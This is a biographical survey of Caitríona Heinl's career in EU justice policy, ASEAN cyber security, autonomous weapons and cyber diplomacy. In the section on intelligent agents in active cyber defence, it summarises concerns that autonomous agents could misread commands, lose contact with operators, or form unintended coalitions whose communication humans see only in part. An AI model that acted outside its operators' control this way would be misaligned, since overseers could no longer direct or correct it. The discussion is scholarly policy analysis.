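# Caitríona Heinl: a career in cyber, technology and defence policy, from Dublin to Singapore and The Azure Forum

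## Legal training and EU justice policy in Dublin, to 2012

Caitríona Heinl is an Irish policy researcher who works on cyber security, emerging technology and defence. The earliest post in her published profiles is at the Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA), a policy institute in Dublin, where she worked on EU justice policy until 2012. She then spent nearly six years in Singapore, until 2018, first as a research fellow at the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) at Nanyang Technological University, and then, in 2017 and 2018, on a cyber-risk project at the university's business school. After returning to Ireland she founded The Azure Forum for Contemporary Security Strategy, a think tank that was publishing by 2020. She sat on the Irish government's Commission on the Defence Forces from 2020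 to 2022. She also became a founding director of the Irish Defence and Security Association (IDSA), a trade body for defence and security companies that dates from 2021.

Heinl has a first-class honours degree in commerce and law from University College Dublin and the University of Innsbruck, and an MPhil in International Relations from Cambridge, according to the Azure Forum's *Caitríona Heinl*, the fullest of the profiles. She also qualified as a solicitor in England and Wales and as an attorney in New York. The profiles give no years for these qualifications. The only indication of their order is in Pitt Cyber's *Caitríona Heinl*, a page from the University of Pittsburgh's cyber institute, which places the legal qualifications after the first degree.

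Most facts about her career come from profiles like these, which she or her employers supplied. The profiles share much of their wording, so their agreement adds little evidence. They are the only source for her degrees and legal admissions. There is better evidence for the Dublin years. EU documents and a press report confirm that the study of online content described below existed and that the IIEA won the contract for it, though none of them names her. A 2012 book names her and describes her job. The IIEA published the book while it employed her, so it is not fully independent, but it dates from the time and gives her a more modest title than the later profiles do.

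### The IIEA and its justice group

The IIEA hosts discussions among officials, politicians, lawyers and outside experts, and publishes research on European and international policy. It takes no positions, and its authors are responsible for their own views. In 2006, the institute, then called the Institute of European Affairs, chose counter-terrorism, immigration and integration as research priorities, according to The Irish Times' *The war on online terror*.

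Heinl worked there on justice and home affairs, the EU's label for policing, criminal law, asylum, borders and cooperation between courts. The institute had a standing group on the subject and a Justice Steering Committee, which *European Criminal Justice Post-Lisbon* (Regan, Purcell and colleagues, 2012) describes as a neutral forum for Irish practitioners and foreign guests. Guests included ministers, members of the European Parliament, attorneys general, and current and former heads of Europol, the EU police agency, and Eurojust, which coordinates national prosecutors.

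The later profiles credit Heinl with leading both the group and the committee, and with responsibility for the research. The 2012 book instead lists Nora Owen, Minister for Justice from 1994 to 1997, as chair; Eugene Regan, a senior barrister and former senator, as project leader; and Heinl as "lead researcher". The accounts are compatible if "led" refers to the research, which is the safer reading. SIEW's *Caitriona Heinl*, a speaker profile from her time at CENS, adds that she belonged to a European Parliament project that informed Irish citizens about the parliament's work.

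### The study of violent radical content online

In November 2008 EU governments agreed to criminalise public provocation to terrorism, recruitment for it and training for it in every member state, with national laws due by December 2010. The decision did not settle who should deal with websites used for these purposes, or how. In 2009 the European Commission contracted two studies to help with this, according to its *Taking stock of EU Counter-Terrorism Measures* (2010). One covered technical tools for detecting violent radical content, and the other covered non-legislative measures to stop its distribution, such as codes of practice or agreements between police and internet companies.

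The IIEA won the second contract against 11 other candidates, many of them large consultancies, according to Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site. In 2008 the institute's research on online radicalisation was the most-cited source in a Commission study that advised against an EU-wide censorship system. Johnny Ryan, the senior researcher behind that work, led the new project. The other experts were Gilbert Ramsay, who had written a UN report on preventing radicalisation, Kurt Einzinger, a former president of the European association of internet providers, and Tim Stevens of King's College London.

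EU countries already had arrangements against child abuse material online. The researchers were to examine what different countries did and advise the Commission whether any of these measures would also work against terrorist propaganda. Heinl similarly describes the project as covering methods used across the member states against other illegal content, and the ways in which industry, law enforcement agencies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) worked together.

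The partners listed for the planned cooperation included Europol, representing the police, and EuroISPA, representing internet providers. They also included INHOPE, the association of internet hotlines, and INACH, a network of groups opposing online hate. A hotline takes reports from the public, assesses whether the material is likely to be illegal, and alerts the police and the company hosting it. The Commission wanted a similar system for violent propaganda, so that ordinary users could report concerns while the internet stayed open.

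How well the comparison carries over is debatable. Abuse images are illegal in themselves, and a trained analyst can usually recognise them. A sermon or a battlefield video may be incitement, reporting or opinion depending on who posts it and why, so a provider that removes it without a court order is making a judgement about speech. Einzinger described the challenge as balancing effective policing against personal freedom and private communication.

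Meanwhile the Commission was pursuing the same idea directly with the companies. A conference on 27 November 2009 opened a dialogue between police and the internet industry to develop a "European Agreement Model", a set of principles for cooperation against illegal activity online. A second conference followed in May 2010. In January 2011 the Council of the EU's *EU Action Plan on combating terrorism* (2011) described the model as still under development and said the results of both studies were expected that year, although the IIEA's had been due in autumn 2010.

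Heinl dates her part in the study to 2011, which fits the delay. The Azure Forum profile describes her work as legal research and in-house project management, and the SIEW profile calls her a legal researcher on the study. Silicon Republic's article, written when the contract was new, does not mention her. She was part of the team on a project that Ryan had designed, or at least been the public face of, and nothing links a particular recommendation to her.

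The non-legislative approach continued for a few more years. In October 2011, officials and companies met in Amsterdam for the first workshop of Clean IT, a Dutch-led project to draft general principles against terrorist use of the internet, according to the November edition of the Council of the EU's *EU Action Plan on combating terrorism* (2011). *Preventing the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online*, from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, reports that both the Commission and the technology companies eventually concluded that voluntary cooperation was not enough. Binding rules have applied since 7 June 2022. They give a platform one hour to take down content after an official order, and systematic breaches can cost it up to 4% of its turnover, according to the Council of the EU's *EU rules to fight terrorist content online*.

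### *European Criminal Justice Post-Lisbon*

Heinl's second large project in Dublin was a book, which the IIEA published in May 2012. It is about how the Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, changed criminal justice in the EU and Ireland's place in it. Before the treaty, governments largely settled police and criminal law matters among themselves, by unanimity. Afterwards, most measures needed only a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament's agreement. From December 2014, the EU's Court of Justice would have full powers of review, and the Commission could take action against states that failed to comply.

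Ireland had negotiated an exception, which Brian Purcell, then the top official at the Department of Justice and Equality, discussed in his chapter. Ireland stands outside new measures in this area unless it opts in, either within three months of a proposal or after its adoption. By Purcell's count, it had joined eighteen of about twenty-two criminal justice measures and stayed out of three, including the European Investigation Order, a common system for obtaining evidence from another member state. Ireland objected partly because the order would let a foreign prosecutor or judge deal directly with an Irish counterpart, whereas Irish law routes such requests through a central authority. The government had promised to review the opt-in arrangement within three years of the treaty, and Ireland was to hold the EU presidency in the first half of 2013, so the book had an obvious audience in Dublin.

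Most of the other contributors also ran, or had run, the institutions they wrote about. Regan wrote the overview. Martin Callinan, the head of the Irish police, wrote on police cooperation, and James Hamilton, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, on prosecution. Eugene Corcoran described the body he headed, the Criminal Assets Bureau, which seizes the proceeds of crime through civil proceedings. Paul Gallagher, a former Attorney General, and the barrister Francis Kieran wrote on judicial protection. They argued that courts should generally presume that other member states respect fundamental rights, but that evidence must be able to rebut the presumption. Billy Hawkes, the Data Protection Commissioner, wrote on privacy. The last chapter is a speech that Eric Holder, the US Attorney General, gave at the institute.

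Contributors like these have inside knowledge but are somewhat less detached from their subject. Purcell finds from Ireland's record that it is actively committed to cooperation, and according to the book's introduction, Corcoran presents his bureau as a model for Europe. Hawkes, the main dissenter, points out that Ireland had some of the EU's longest retention periods for telecommunications records and one of its loosest regimes for access to them.

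Heinl wrote none of the chapters, so although the book is good evidence of what she worked on and with whom, it is poor evidence of her views. According to the acknowledgements, which describe her contribution as "indispensable", she coordinated and managed the project, worked with the authors, and edited the content with Regan and Jill Donoghue, the institute's director of research. Joe Brosnan, a former head of the justice department, reviewed the chapters. Her later profile is consistent with this, listing her as project and content editor alongside Regan. The IIEA's web summary, *European Criminal Justice Post-Lisbon*, names only Regan as editor.

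### From justice policy to cyber security

Cyber security was already part of the justice portfolio by then. The Lisbon Treaty lists computer crime, alongside terrorism and arms trafficking, among the serious cross-border offences for which the EU may set minimum definitions and penalties. Purcell's list of measures Ireland had joined includes a draft directive on attacks against information systems. The January 2011 action plan presents the Commission's proposal as a response to new crimes such as large-scale cyber attacks. It also discusses Stuxnet, a computer worm that threatened industrial control systems and showed that a software attack could do physical damage, and reports the first cyber exercise to involve every member state, in November 2010. The radical-content study appears in the plan's chapter on prevention.

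Hawkes's chapter on data protection examines what happens when police use data that companies collected for other reasons, such as airline bookings, bank transfers and phone records. An EU directive then required telecommunications firms to keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. Hawkes saw a danger of discrimination against whole groups and warned that automated decisions based on data mining carry a high risk of wrongly flagging innocent people. He also argued that partnerships between police and private firms, including internet providers, weaken the principle that personal data should be used only for its original purpose. This objection applies directly to the kind of cooperation the IIEA had been studying for the Commission a year before. Heinl had worked on both texts, so she had encountered the arguments for and against bringing internet companies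 into security work.

She seems to have carried this over into her work after the move. Her publications from 2013 include a report for the Singapore government on public-private partnerships in cyber security, and a commentary on private citizens' role in cyber security and data privacy. This is an inference from titles and topics, since her publication list includes nothing under her own name from the Dublin years that makes the connection.

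Criminal law has limits in this field. A European Arrest Warrant can bring a suspect from one member state to another, but it is of little use against an attacker who works for a foreign government. States rely on diplomacy to deal with such attackers, and diplomatic vocabulary recurs throughout the rest of Heinl's career.

Cyber norms are voluntary rules for how states should use computer networks. A UN group of governmental experts agreed on a set of them in 2015. Under one of them, states should take reasonable steps to prevent the spread of malicious tools and to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that buyers can trust the equipment they install. Heinl's profile lists a 2018 submission to the UN's disarmament office on how states might put this norm into practice.

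Confidence-building measures, such as contact points and exchanges of information, are more practical steps that lower the risk of states misreading each other. The defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), for instance, planned a direct communications link, which would let a minister who discovers an intrusion in a military network ask a counterpart about it before assuming the worst. Heinl spoke on the cyber side of the plan at a workshop in Brunei in August 2014.

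Diplomats also classify meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments. The Brunei workshop was a Track 1 meeting, which Heinl attended as an invited specialist. Track 1.5 talks bring together officials and outside experts, which lets participants try out ideas before any government has to adopt them as policy. The annual conference on cyber norms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supported by the US State Department, is a Track 1.5 meeting. Heinl joined its organising committee in 2019.

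## Research in Singapore on cyber security and autonomous technology, 2012 to 2018

Heinl joined CENS as a research fellow in 2012. The centre dates from April 2006 and works closely with the National Security Coordination Secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office. It employs Singaporean and foreign analysts. According to the author's note in her *National Security Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015), Heinl was responsible for cyber security research in the centre's Homeland Defence Programme.

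According to the Azure Forum profile, part of her job was to provide policy analysis directly to the secretariat and other agencies. The secretariat commissioned reports from her on how India and China organise their cyber security. In 2016 she wrote three more reports for Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, on how ASEAN countries could build up their skills and institutions. She also led the planning of a conference on emerging cyber threats that CENS and the secretariat held in July 2015. RSIS prints a notice on its working papers that the views are the author's own, so her public papers are evidence of her views rather than of Singapore's policy.

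### A cyber security plan for ASEAN

Heinl's main work on the region is *Regional Cyber Security* (2013), an RSIS working paper. A later version, *Regional Cybersecurity* (2014), appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Asia Policy*. In both, she concludes that ASEAN's ten members were not doing enough together about cross-border cyber attacks.

ASEAN had no common framework for cyber security in 2013. Its official documents were vague, and its calendar of meetings for that year did not include the subject. A technology plan running to 2015 did call for minimum standards of network security and a council to promote cooperation among national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which handle attacks and warn others about them. The council had met only twice by June 2013, and Heinl thought it was moving too slowly. The members had agreed in 2003 that each would have a national team by 2005,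 but the last of the ten, Laos, did not set one up until February 2012.

The members were also at very different stages of development. Singapore had about 1,500 mobile phones per 1,000 people and Myanmar about 26. Heinl argued that this gap could help, though it might seem a reason to put off common rules. A country only now building its networks can include security from the start and learn from others' mistakes, whereas a richer country has to add it to systems that private companies already run. Myanmar, for example, was awarding telecommunications licences in 2013 and could have written minimum standards into the contracts. But a government with few specialists may be unable to check whether a company meets such terms. Heinl proposed training and technical help from better-equipped ASEAN members, the EU or UN-linked bodies.

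She made nine recommendations. ASEAN should have a permanent coordinating body, or at least a rotating coordinator with a contact point in each country, and should consider a regional CERT. It should also secure its own secretariat, which intruders had access to for ten months from October 2006. She also proposed a regional "hub of excellence" to train specialists, and common standards to protect the supply chain for hardware and software. Her other proposals covered public awareness and civil liberties, cooperation among police and armed forces, and closer ties with outside partners.

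The remaining proposal was a common position on international law and responsible state behaviour, which Heinl (2013) had already urged in a commentary that June. In the working paper, she argued that governments cannot prevent the creation of advanced cyber capabilities and should therefore agree to limit their use, such as by promising not to carry out destructive attacks within the region. She later took a similar view of what governments could prevent in autonomous technology.

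Heinl recognised that ASEAN decides by consensus, has a small secretariat and avoids intervening in its members' affairs, so she expected measures that helped trade and development to come before politically sensitive ones. But many of her models came from the EU, which can pass binding laws, and she said less about how ASEAN governments would reach agreement. Much of her evidence on threats came from security companies such as McAfee, which sell protection against the dangers they describe. The paper discussed Stuxnet and attacks on infrastructure, but the regional incidents she listed from January 2012 to August 2013 were mostly defaced websites, leaked data and online fraud. These incidents support the case for better cooperation between police forces and response teams more strongly than they support fears of physical destruction.

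Several of the things she proposed now exist. ASEAN members endorsed the UN's cyber norms in principle in 2018, Singapore launched a regional centre of excellence in 2019, and a regional CERT opened there in 2024. These developments do not show that her paper had any influence, because the EU already had a regional response team and a cyber security agency in 2013, and any ASEAN official who looked abroad could have found the ideas there.

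The new bodies have not solved the problem she described. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience in Southeast Asia*, an analysis from the Singapore-based commentary site Fulcrum, calls the regional arrangements "nascent" and credits Malaysia and Singapore with most of the progress. Governments still hesitate to share sensitive information, and their legal requirements differ. In *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace*, Abdul Rahman (2026) argues that cyber threats could undermine ASEAN's plans for digital economic integration.

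### Military cooperation in cyberspace

Heinl's proposal for closer defence cooperation raised the question of what, if anything, armed forces should do in cyberspace. She examined this with Sergei Boeke of Leiden University. According to the university's *Cyber Governance and National Security*, the Dutch Ministry of Defence and Ministry of Security and Justice had asked his centre for research to inform the 2015 Global Conference on Cyber Space in The Hague.

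RSIS and Leiden held a closed roundtable in 2014, with support from the Dutch defence ministry. It covered the military's role in cyberspace, its part in responding to a national crisis, and cooperation between different countries' armed forces. *Civil-Military Relations & International Military Cooperation in Cyberspace* (Heinl and Boeke, 2015) then set out a position for a session in The Hague that April, where government and NATO representatives discussed it.

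A version for a NATO-linked conference followed in May, with Matthijs Veenendaal as a third author. In *Civil-military relations and international military cooperation in cyber security*, Boeke, Heinl and Veenendaal (2015) note that many states were writing national cyber strategies and attention had gone to acquiring technical capacity, but the exact responsibilities of the armed forces often remained unclear. If hackers disable a power grid, for instance, the operator, the police, a civilian agency and the army may all have some claim to respond, and a foreign government may not know which of them to call.

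### Intelligent agents in active cyber defence

Heinl's first substantial paper on artificial intelligence appeared in NATO CCD COE's *2014 6th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, the peer-reviewed proceedings of an annual conference in Tallinn. The publisher is a cyber defence research centre that NATO accredits but does not command. The theme that year was active cyber defence, meaning proactive measures against attackers.

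Heinl uses "intelligent agent" to mean software that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve a goal. Such an agent must at least take initiative, react to events and communicate. Her examples of AI, typical of the time, are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and Apple's Siri.

She expected such agents to find patterns across large streams of data, notice unusual behaviour by users or machines, detect intrusions, and give commanders a current picture of their networks. Fixed automation could do some of this, but it follows rules written in advance. New vulnerabilities, attacks and breakdowns can arrive at any time and all at once, and malicious software was becoming more adaptable. People could not keep up with the volume and speed either. A US defence report from 2013 described system administrators as overworked and inadequately trained. Heinl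 therefore looked to software that could learn and adjust.

To show where AI would help most, Heinl used a model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, of how a cyber attack unfolds. The attacker studies a target, prepares malicious software and delivers it, perhaps by email. The software runs, installs itself and connects to a server that the attacker controls. It then steals, alters or destroys data. Defenders get their first real chance to act at delivery, but many notice nothing until the software connects to the server. A break-in can take minutes but go undiscovered for months. Heinl thought AI would be especially valuable early in that period, by detecting the intrusion sooner and helping people decide what to do.

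Legal difficulties begin when a defender acts outside its own network. Setting up a decoy system to attract intruders, or cutting an infected computer's link to the attacker's server, did not appear to be illegal, but "hacking back", or entering someone else's system without permission, generally was. The CNAS study found the law unclear on some steps, such as repairing a third party's server that an attacker had taken over. Tracing an attacker may also involve several countries, each with its own computer crime laws. Heinl advised obtaining legal certainty before using AI for such actions, even where a lawyer might argue that the law is unclear.

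Oona Hathaway, an American law professor, argued in the same proceedings that if a cyber attack counts as an illegal use of force, a state that hits back by similar means also breaks the UN Charter, unless the attack was grave enough to justify self-defence. The state may still block traffic or impose sanctions. On this view, the law forbids states from taking some of the actions that Heinl treats as falling into a legal gap.

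Heinl worried more about fully autonomous agents. She drew on Alessandro Guarino, who had described software that could study a target, choose its weak points and devise its own method of attack. Its makers might not know in advance which system it would attack or how, and it was unclear whether the state that created it would always be responsible. She also cited Enn Tyugu, an Estonian computer scientist, on control. An agent might misread a situation or a command, or lose contact with its operators. Groups of agents might form coalitions that nobody intended, because human controllers would see only part of their communication.

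Both men suggested technical safeguards, including identifying marks in the code and self-destruction if contact fails. Heinl supported these but doubted that anyone could enforce them, since a hostile government or criminal group has no reason to comply. She had the same doubt about law, arguing that an outright ban "could be close to impossible to enforce" and that people will probably build any tool they can. She instead proposed modest steps: guidelines for policymakers, planning for a wide range of scenarios, more technical knowledge in government, and early public discussion.

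The paper is a survey for which Heinl tested no software. Her account of what agents could do rests largely on Tyugu, Guarino and official forecasts. Some of those forecasts were very loose, such as a British defence ministry suggestion that quantum computing might raise processing capability 100 billion times. The expectation that software would find weaknesses on its own has proved much more accurate. In August 2025 the finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, entered systems that found and repaired flaws in open-source software without human help. Those systems protected code in its owners' interests, so the contest does not settle when a machine may act on somebody else's computer.

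### What counts as autonomous

The following year Heinl extended her research from software to weapons and robots. Part 1 of *National Security Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015) defines autonomy as independence from human control, which machines can have to varying degrees. She borrows a four-level scale from the Israeli analyst Liran Antebi. At the first level, a person makes every decision, as with a remote-controlled toy car. At the second, a machine works alone once someone switches it on, like a robotic vacuum cleaner. At the third, a supervised system can start a range of actions itself, within limits and with a human's approval or instructions. At the fourth, a system receives targets from people and works out how to deal with them, though an operator can still intervene.

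A 2012 US Department of Defense directive uses a different definition: an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A drone that plans its own attack on a target chosen by an officer is therefore fully autonomous on Antebi's scale but semi-autonomous under the directive, so governments discussing "full autonomy" may be referring to different kinds of weapon.

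Heinl also includes a list of factors from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, such as the quality of a machine's sensors, how often it communicates and where it may operate. A machine confined to a simple environment has fewer choices to make, so its behaviour is easier to predict. The list is probably more useful to a regulator than a single scale, because it identifies things a rule could restrict.

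### Military and cyber implications

South Korea and Israel had already deployed robotic sentries that could carry weapons. Some Israeli analysts thought fully autonomous weapons were too far off to be worth debating, while Robert Work, who became US Deputy Secretary of Defense, argued that armed forces should prepare for them. Heinl agreed with those who wanted the discussion to start early.

Autonomous weapons appealed to militaries because machines can react faster than soldiers, stay in place longer and go where people would die. They might also suit countries with ageing populations, such as Japan, that struggle to find recruits. But a leader who risks no soldiers may use force sooner. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, warned that an enemy facing robots might attack civilians instead. Heinl was particularly concerned about Asia, where states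 with territorial disputes were increasing their defence spending and had no mechanisms for preventing misunderstandings over such weapons.

She thought the debate was neglecting cyber security. An attacker who gets into an unmanned vehicle's software may be able to shut it down or take it over, so a force that relies on such machines has a new weakness. The control problems in her 2014 paper also apply, since the same kind of agent can run a robot. She wrote that it was "not very clear" whether the US directive covered systems for cyberspace operations, but its applicability section expressly excludes them. The exclusion supports her argument, because it left autonomous cyber weapons outside the main policy of the time.

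Heinl also reported a view that AI might never match a person working closely with a computer. The evidence was a series of chess events in which teams of people and computers beat both grandmasters and machines. Chess engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

### Legal gaps and the argument over a ban

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. In part 2, Heinl asks whether a machine could make either judgement, especially when an enemy is hiding among civilians or trying to surrender. States that belong to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be lawful. If a state cannot establish that an autonomous weapon would comply, the weapon may be illegal. Autonomous weapons also raise questions under human rights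 law about the right to life and human dignity.

Assigning responsibility is harder still, because a court cannot hold a robot accountable and a commander may not have foreseen what it would do. Heyns called this uncharted territory and asked whether the commander or the state should answer for the robot's actions.

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty banning the development, sale and use of autonomous weapons. In May 2013, Heyns recommended a freeze on development until states agreed on an international framework. The case for acting early is that restrictions may come too late once armies have bought the weapons and built their plans around them. Heyns also objected on moral grounds to letting machines without compassion kill people. Yet he accepted that human soldiers make mistakes and act in anger, and said the machines should be compared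 with those soldiers rather than with an ideal.

Opponents of a ban gave this last point more weight. They argued that a machine feels no desire for revenge and that programmers could make it hold fire in cases of doubt unless someone shoots first. If it harmed fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more deaths. Heinl reports this argument but notes that nobody knew whether machines would reach that standard.

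Her own objection to a ban or moratorium on research was that it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to enforce. Autonomous technology is dual-use, so the same components can guide a civilian delivery vehicle or a weapon. Companies were doing much of the work, and Google had recently bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the AI company DeepMind. An inspector would have trouble telling which projects to stop, and governments did not want to give up the economic benefits. She preferred to exchange information, develop good practice and review the technology often. She cited Britain's 2010 defence review, which had recommended more frequent reviews so that governments could leave some decisions until they knew more.

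This argument is strong against policing laboratories but weaker against a ban on use, which the campaigners also wanted. Outsiders can observe more of a weapon's use, because armies train with their weapons and leave evidence when they fire them. The convention under which states were discussing autonomous weapons already had a precedent in its 1995 protocol on lasers designed to blind people, which left ordinary laser research alone. In her ASEAN paper, Heinl had also distinguished creating a capability from using it, but she does not develop the distinction here. Regular reviews restrain nobody unless governments agree beforehand what they must do if a result is worrying.

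At the first UN talks on the subject, an informal meeting in Geneva in May 2014, most governments said it was too early to negotiate even a definition. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017. Its later mandate was to work out elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026.

### Misuse and ethics

Heinl also worried that terrorists, organised criminals or groups acting for a government might buy commercially available autonomous systems and alter them, and that neither a treaty nor public disapproval would deter them. She recommended closer cooperation between governments, companies and university laboratories, partly so that officials would learn of new developments in time. She did not want controls to stifle innovation, but gave little indication of how to choose between control and innovation when they conflict.

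Heinl was cautious about leaving ethics to companies. Google had set up an internal ethics board after buying DeepMind. Such a board could help researchers avoid problems, but it could also consider only consumer safety and legal liability. She also wanted more public discussion, because voters might welcome machines that spare soldiers' lives or might reject them under the influence of science fiction. Civilian robots raised privacy questions too, since they could read faces and gestures and send the data to a company or a government.

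The report ends with the problem of control. Heinl was not certain that it would always be technically possible to keep a human in charge, even if policy guaranteed it. She wrote her later work on autonomous weapons after she returned to Europe.

### The cyber-risk project, 2017 to 2018

In her last Singapore post, Heinl was responsible for policy on the university's Cyber Risk Management project. Her profiles do not make clear when she moved to it. A profile on the Policy Forum website dates her CENS fellowship from 2012 to 2018, but also says that she transferred to the project. The Azure Forum profile places the project's roundtables, which she organised, in the second half of 2017, so she had changed posts by then. The 2018 date is best read as the end of her time at the university.

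The Cyber Security Agency, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and several global insurance companies had set up the project. One aim was to develop a market for cyber insurance, which covers losses from attacks. Insurers need to estimate how likely an attack is and how much it would cost, but companies often don't disclose attacks because they want to protect their reputations. Government rules on security and reporting therefore affect whether such a market can work. Heinl handled this part of the project.

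At the roundtables, officials, companies and researchers privately discussed what those rules should be, and three reports resulted. Heinl also wrote a 2017 policy brief on how policy specialists could help the insurance market make companies more resilient. Two papers followed in 2018. One presented the project's main observations, and the other examined whether Asia-Pacific countries were moving towards common rules for data protection and cyber security. According to her profile, the work aimed to produce policy recommendations. The profile does not link it to any particular regulation or insurance product.

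## Return to Europe, The Azure Forum and the defence commission, 2018 to 2022

After leaving Singapore in 2018, Heinl held several posts at once. She was Lead Strategist for Asia Pacific at EXEDEC, a consultancy, according to her profile on the Policy Forum website. She also held fellowships at Leiden University's Institute of Security and Global Affairs and at the cyber policy centre of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Her profiles don't give dates for either fellowship, but she was lecturing at Leiden by February 2018. University College Dublin (UCD), where she had studied, made her an adjunct research fellow in its School of Politics and International Relations.

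Her knowledge of Asia was useful to European governments. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs nominated her for a forum of EU and ASEAN specialists in February 2018, and she represented the department at meetings in Brussels on cyber and Asia-Pacific issues.

### Cyber diplomacy for the EU and the UN

Much of her diplomatic work in these years was for EU Cyber Direct, a project of the EU Institute for Security Studies that supports the EU's cyber security talks with other governments. Between 2018 and 2020, she took part in consultations with India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and African countries through the project and related meetings.

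From 2019 the UN ran two sets of talks on how states should behave in cyberspace, one among experts from 25 governments and the other open to every member state. The EU was preparing a paper for both. According to the Azure Forum profile, Heinl ran the session on confidence-building measures at a track 1.5 workshop for that paper in April 2019 and wrote that part of the experts' advice. She also co-wrote *Pathways to Change* (2019) with four others, for the EU's consultations with the smaller UN group. In 2019 and 2020 she sat on a group that considered a future international cyber strategy for the EU, and in 2020 she became co-editor-in-chief of the project's blog, *Directions*. This work shows that EU officials valued her advice, but its effect on the outcome is much harder to show because her papers fed into an EU position that was only one of many in a UN negotiation.

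In 2019 she also taught a session on building trust in cyberspace at UN headquarters, for diplomats from the G77, a coalition of developing countries. The same year she helped train Indonesian officials to apply the UN's cyber norms at home, at a workshop that Britain, Australia and ASPI organised. In her 2013 paper on ASEAN she had recommended this kind of help for governments with few specialists.

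Confidence-building measures are most useful between states that distrust each other, and Heinl spoke to both sides. In September 2019 she attended a closed meeting in Shanghai on military stability in cyberspace and joined a panel at NATO headquarters on China's cyber strategy and intentions. In December 2020 she spoke on regional confidence-building at a forum run by a Russian association for information security.

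### Writing on AI and autonomous weapons

Heinl returned to autonomous weapons in a 2019 policy brief for the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts. According to its title, the brief identifies strategic questions about lethal autonomous weapons for "potential mediation endeavours". Her article "Present day strategic questions related to AI" appeared in the journal *Strategic Review* the same year. In April 2019 she also gave a talk on autonomous weapons and stability at the MIT cyber norms workshop.

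The titles suggest that Heinl's emphasis had shifted towards stability. Her 2015 report had dealt mainly with definitions, law and the enforcement of a ban. Even if two countries' weapons are lawful, they might react to each other within seconds and start a fight that neither government chose, before officials could talk. A mediator can work on this risk without settling whether such weapons should exist, for example by getting rivals to agree on a hotline or to keep the weapons away from a disputed border. That would fit Heinl's earlier preference for exchanging information over prohibition, and nothing in her list of publications and talks suggests that she had come to favour a ban.

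Her third text on the subject is *Maturing Autonomous Cyber Weapons Systems*, a chapter in the 48-chapter *Oxford handbook of cyber security* (Cornish, 2021). Its subtitle refers to the implications for the international regimes on cyber security and autonomous weapons, which governments discuss in different places. The cyber norms come from UN groups in which few people talk about autonomy, while the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have dealt largely with physical weapons that kill people. Software that picks its own targets and attacks them over a network belongs to both subjects, but could be left out of both discussions. In 2015, Heinl had noticed a version of this gap in the US directive.

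The gap matters because one of the UN's 2015 norms depends on intent. Under it, states should not carry out cyber operations, contrary to their legal obligations, that intentionally damage critical infrastructure. A state might release an agent to disrupt an enemy's military logistics, and the agent might work out for itself that the best route is through a power company. The state could then plausibly deny that it intended the resulting damage. In 2014, Heinl had cited Guarino's warning about such unpredictable software.

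Cornish placed that chapter in the handbook's part on future challenges. A second chapter by Heinl, *Technology: Access and Denial*, went in the part on extremism and terrorism. Before publication, her profile listed it under a longer title about terrorists' access to offensive cyber tools and how best to manage the threat. Misuse by terrorists and criminals was also one of her main worries in 2015.

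Meanwhile, she was working on how armed forces could use AI. In 2020 she took part in a series of workshops on applying AI to military training, and her publication list includes a report on them.

### The Irish Defence Forces as an audience

From 2019 Heinl wrote and spoke more often about Ireland's own defence. She lectured to officers on the Defence Forces' command and staff courses in October 2019 and January 2020, first on cyber deterrence and then on threats Ireland might be susceptible to. Deterrence can mean threatening to retaliate or making an attack too unlikely to succeed to be worth attempting, and a small, militarily neutral state has much more scope for the second.

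Heinl's article "National cyber deterrence and the Irish Defence Forces' contribution" appeared in the Defence Forces' annual review (Defence Forces, 2019). The theme that year was technology and the future military, and UCD's politics school was an academic partner. Several people connected with the issue reappear later in Heinl's career. Ben Tonra, a UCD professor of international relations and one of the issue's three editors, became a trustee of The Azure Forum. Matthew O'Neill and Mark Williams, who wrote on cyber warfare and peacekeeping, share their names with two later research fellows at The Azure Forum. The lead editor, Lieutenant Commander Paul Hegarty, joined the secretariat of the Commission on the Defence Forces.

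### The Azure Forum

The Azure Forum's pages give no founding date, but it was active by June 2020, when Heinl started its commentary series, *Strategic Insights*. It also ran a webinar series that year on what governments could learn from the Covid-19 crisis about peace, security and defence.

The Azure Forum's stated purpose is to promote research and debate on "under-examined contemporary risks", and its analysts concentrate on Ireland and other small states. Shortly before founding it, in February 2020, Heinl spoke on a panel at Ireland's National Security Summit about how the country should protect its interests with the means it had, and on another at the IIEA about strategy for small states. A commentary followed in March on what Irish security strategy could learn from cyber security. She probably founded the Forum because she thought Ireland had too little of this discussion, though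 she may also have wanted an institution of her own.

The Forum is a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. This form is common among Irish non-profit bodies, but Azure Forum's *Executive Staff and Governance* describes the Forum as a "profit seeking, trading organisation" with a social mission. It sells its services and puts any profit back into the work. This makes it closer to a research consultancy with a public purpose than to an endowed institute.

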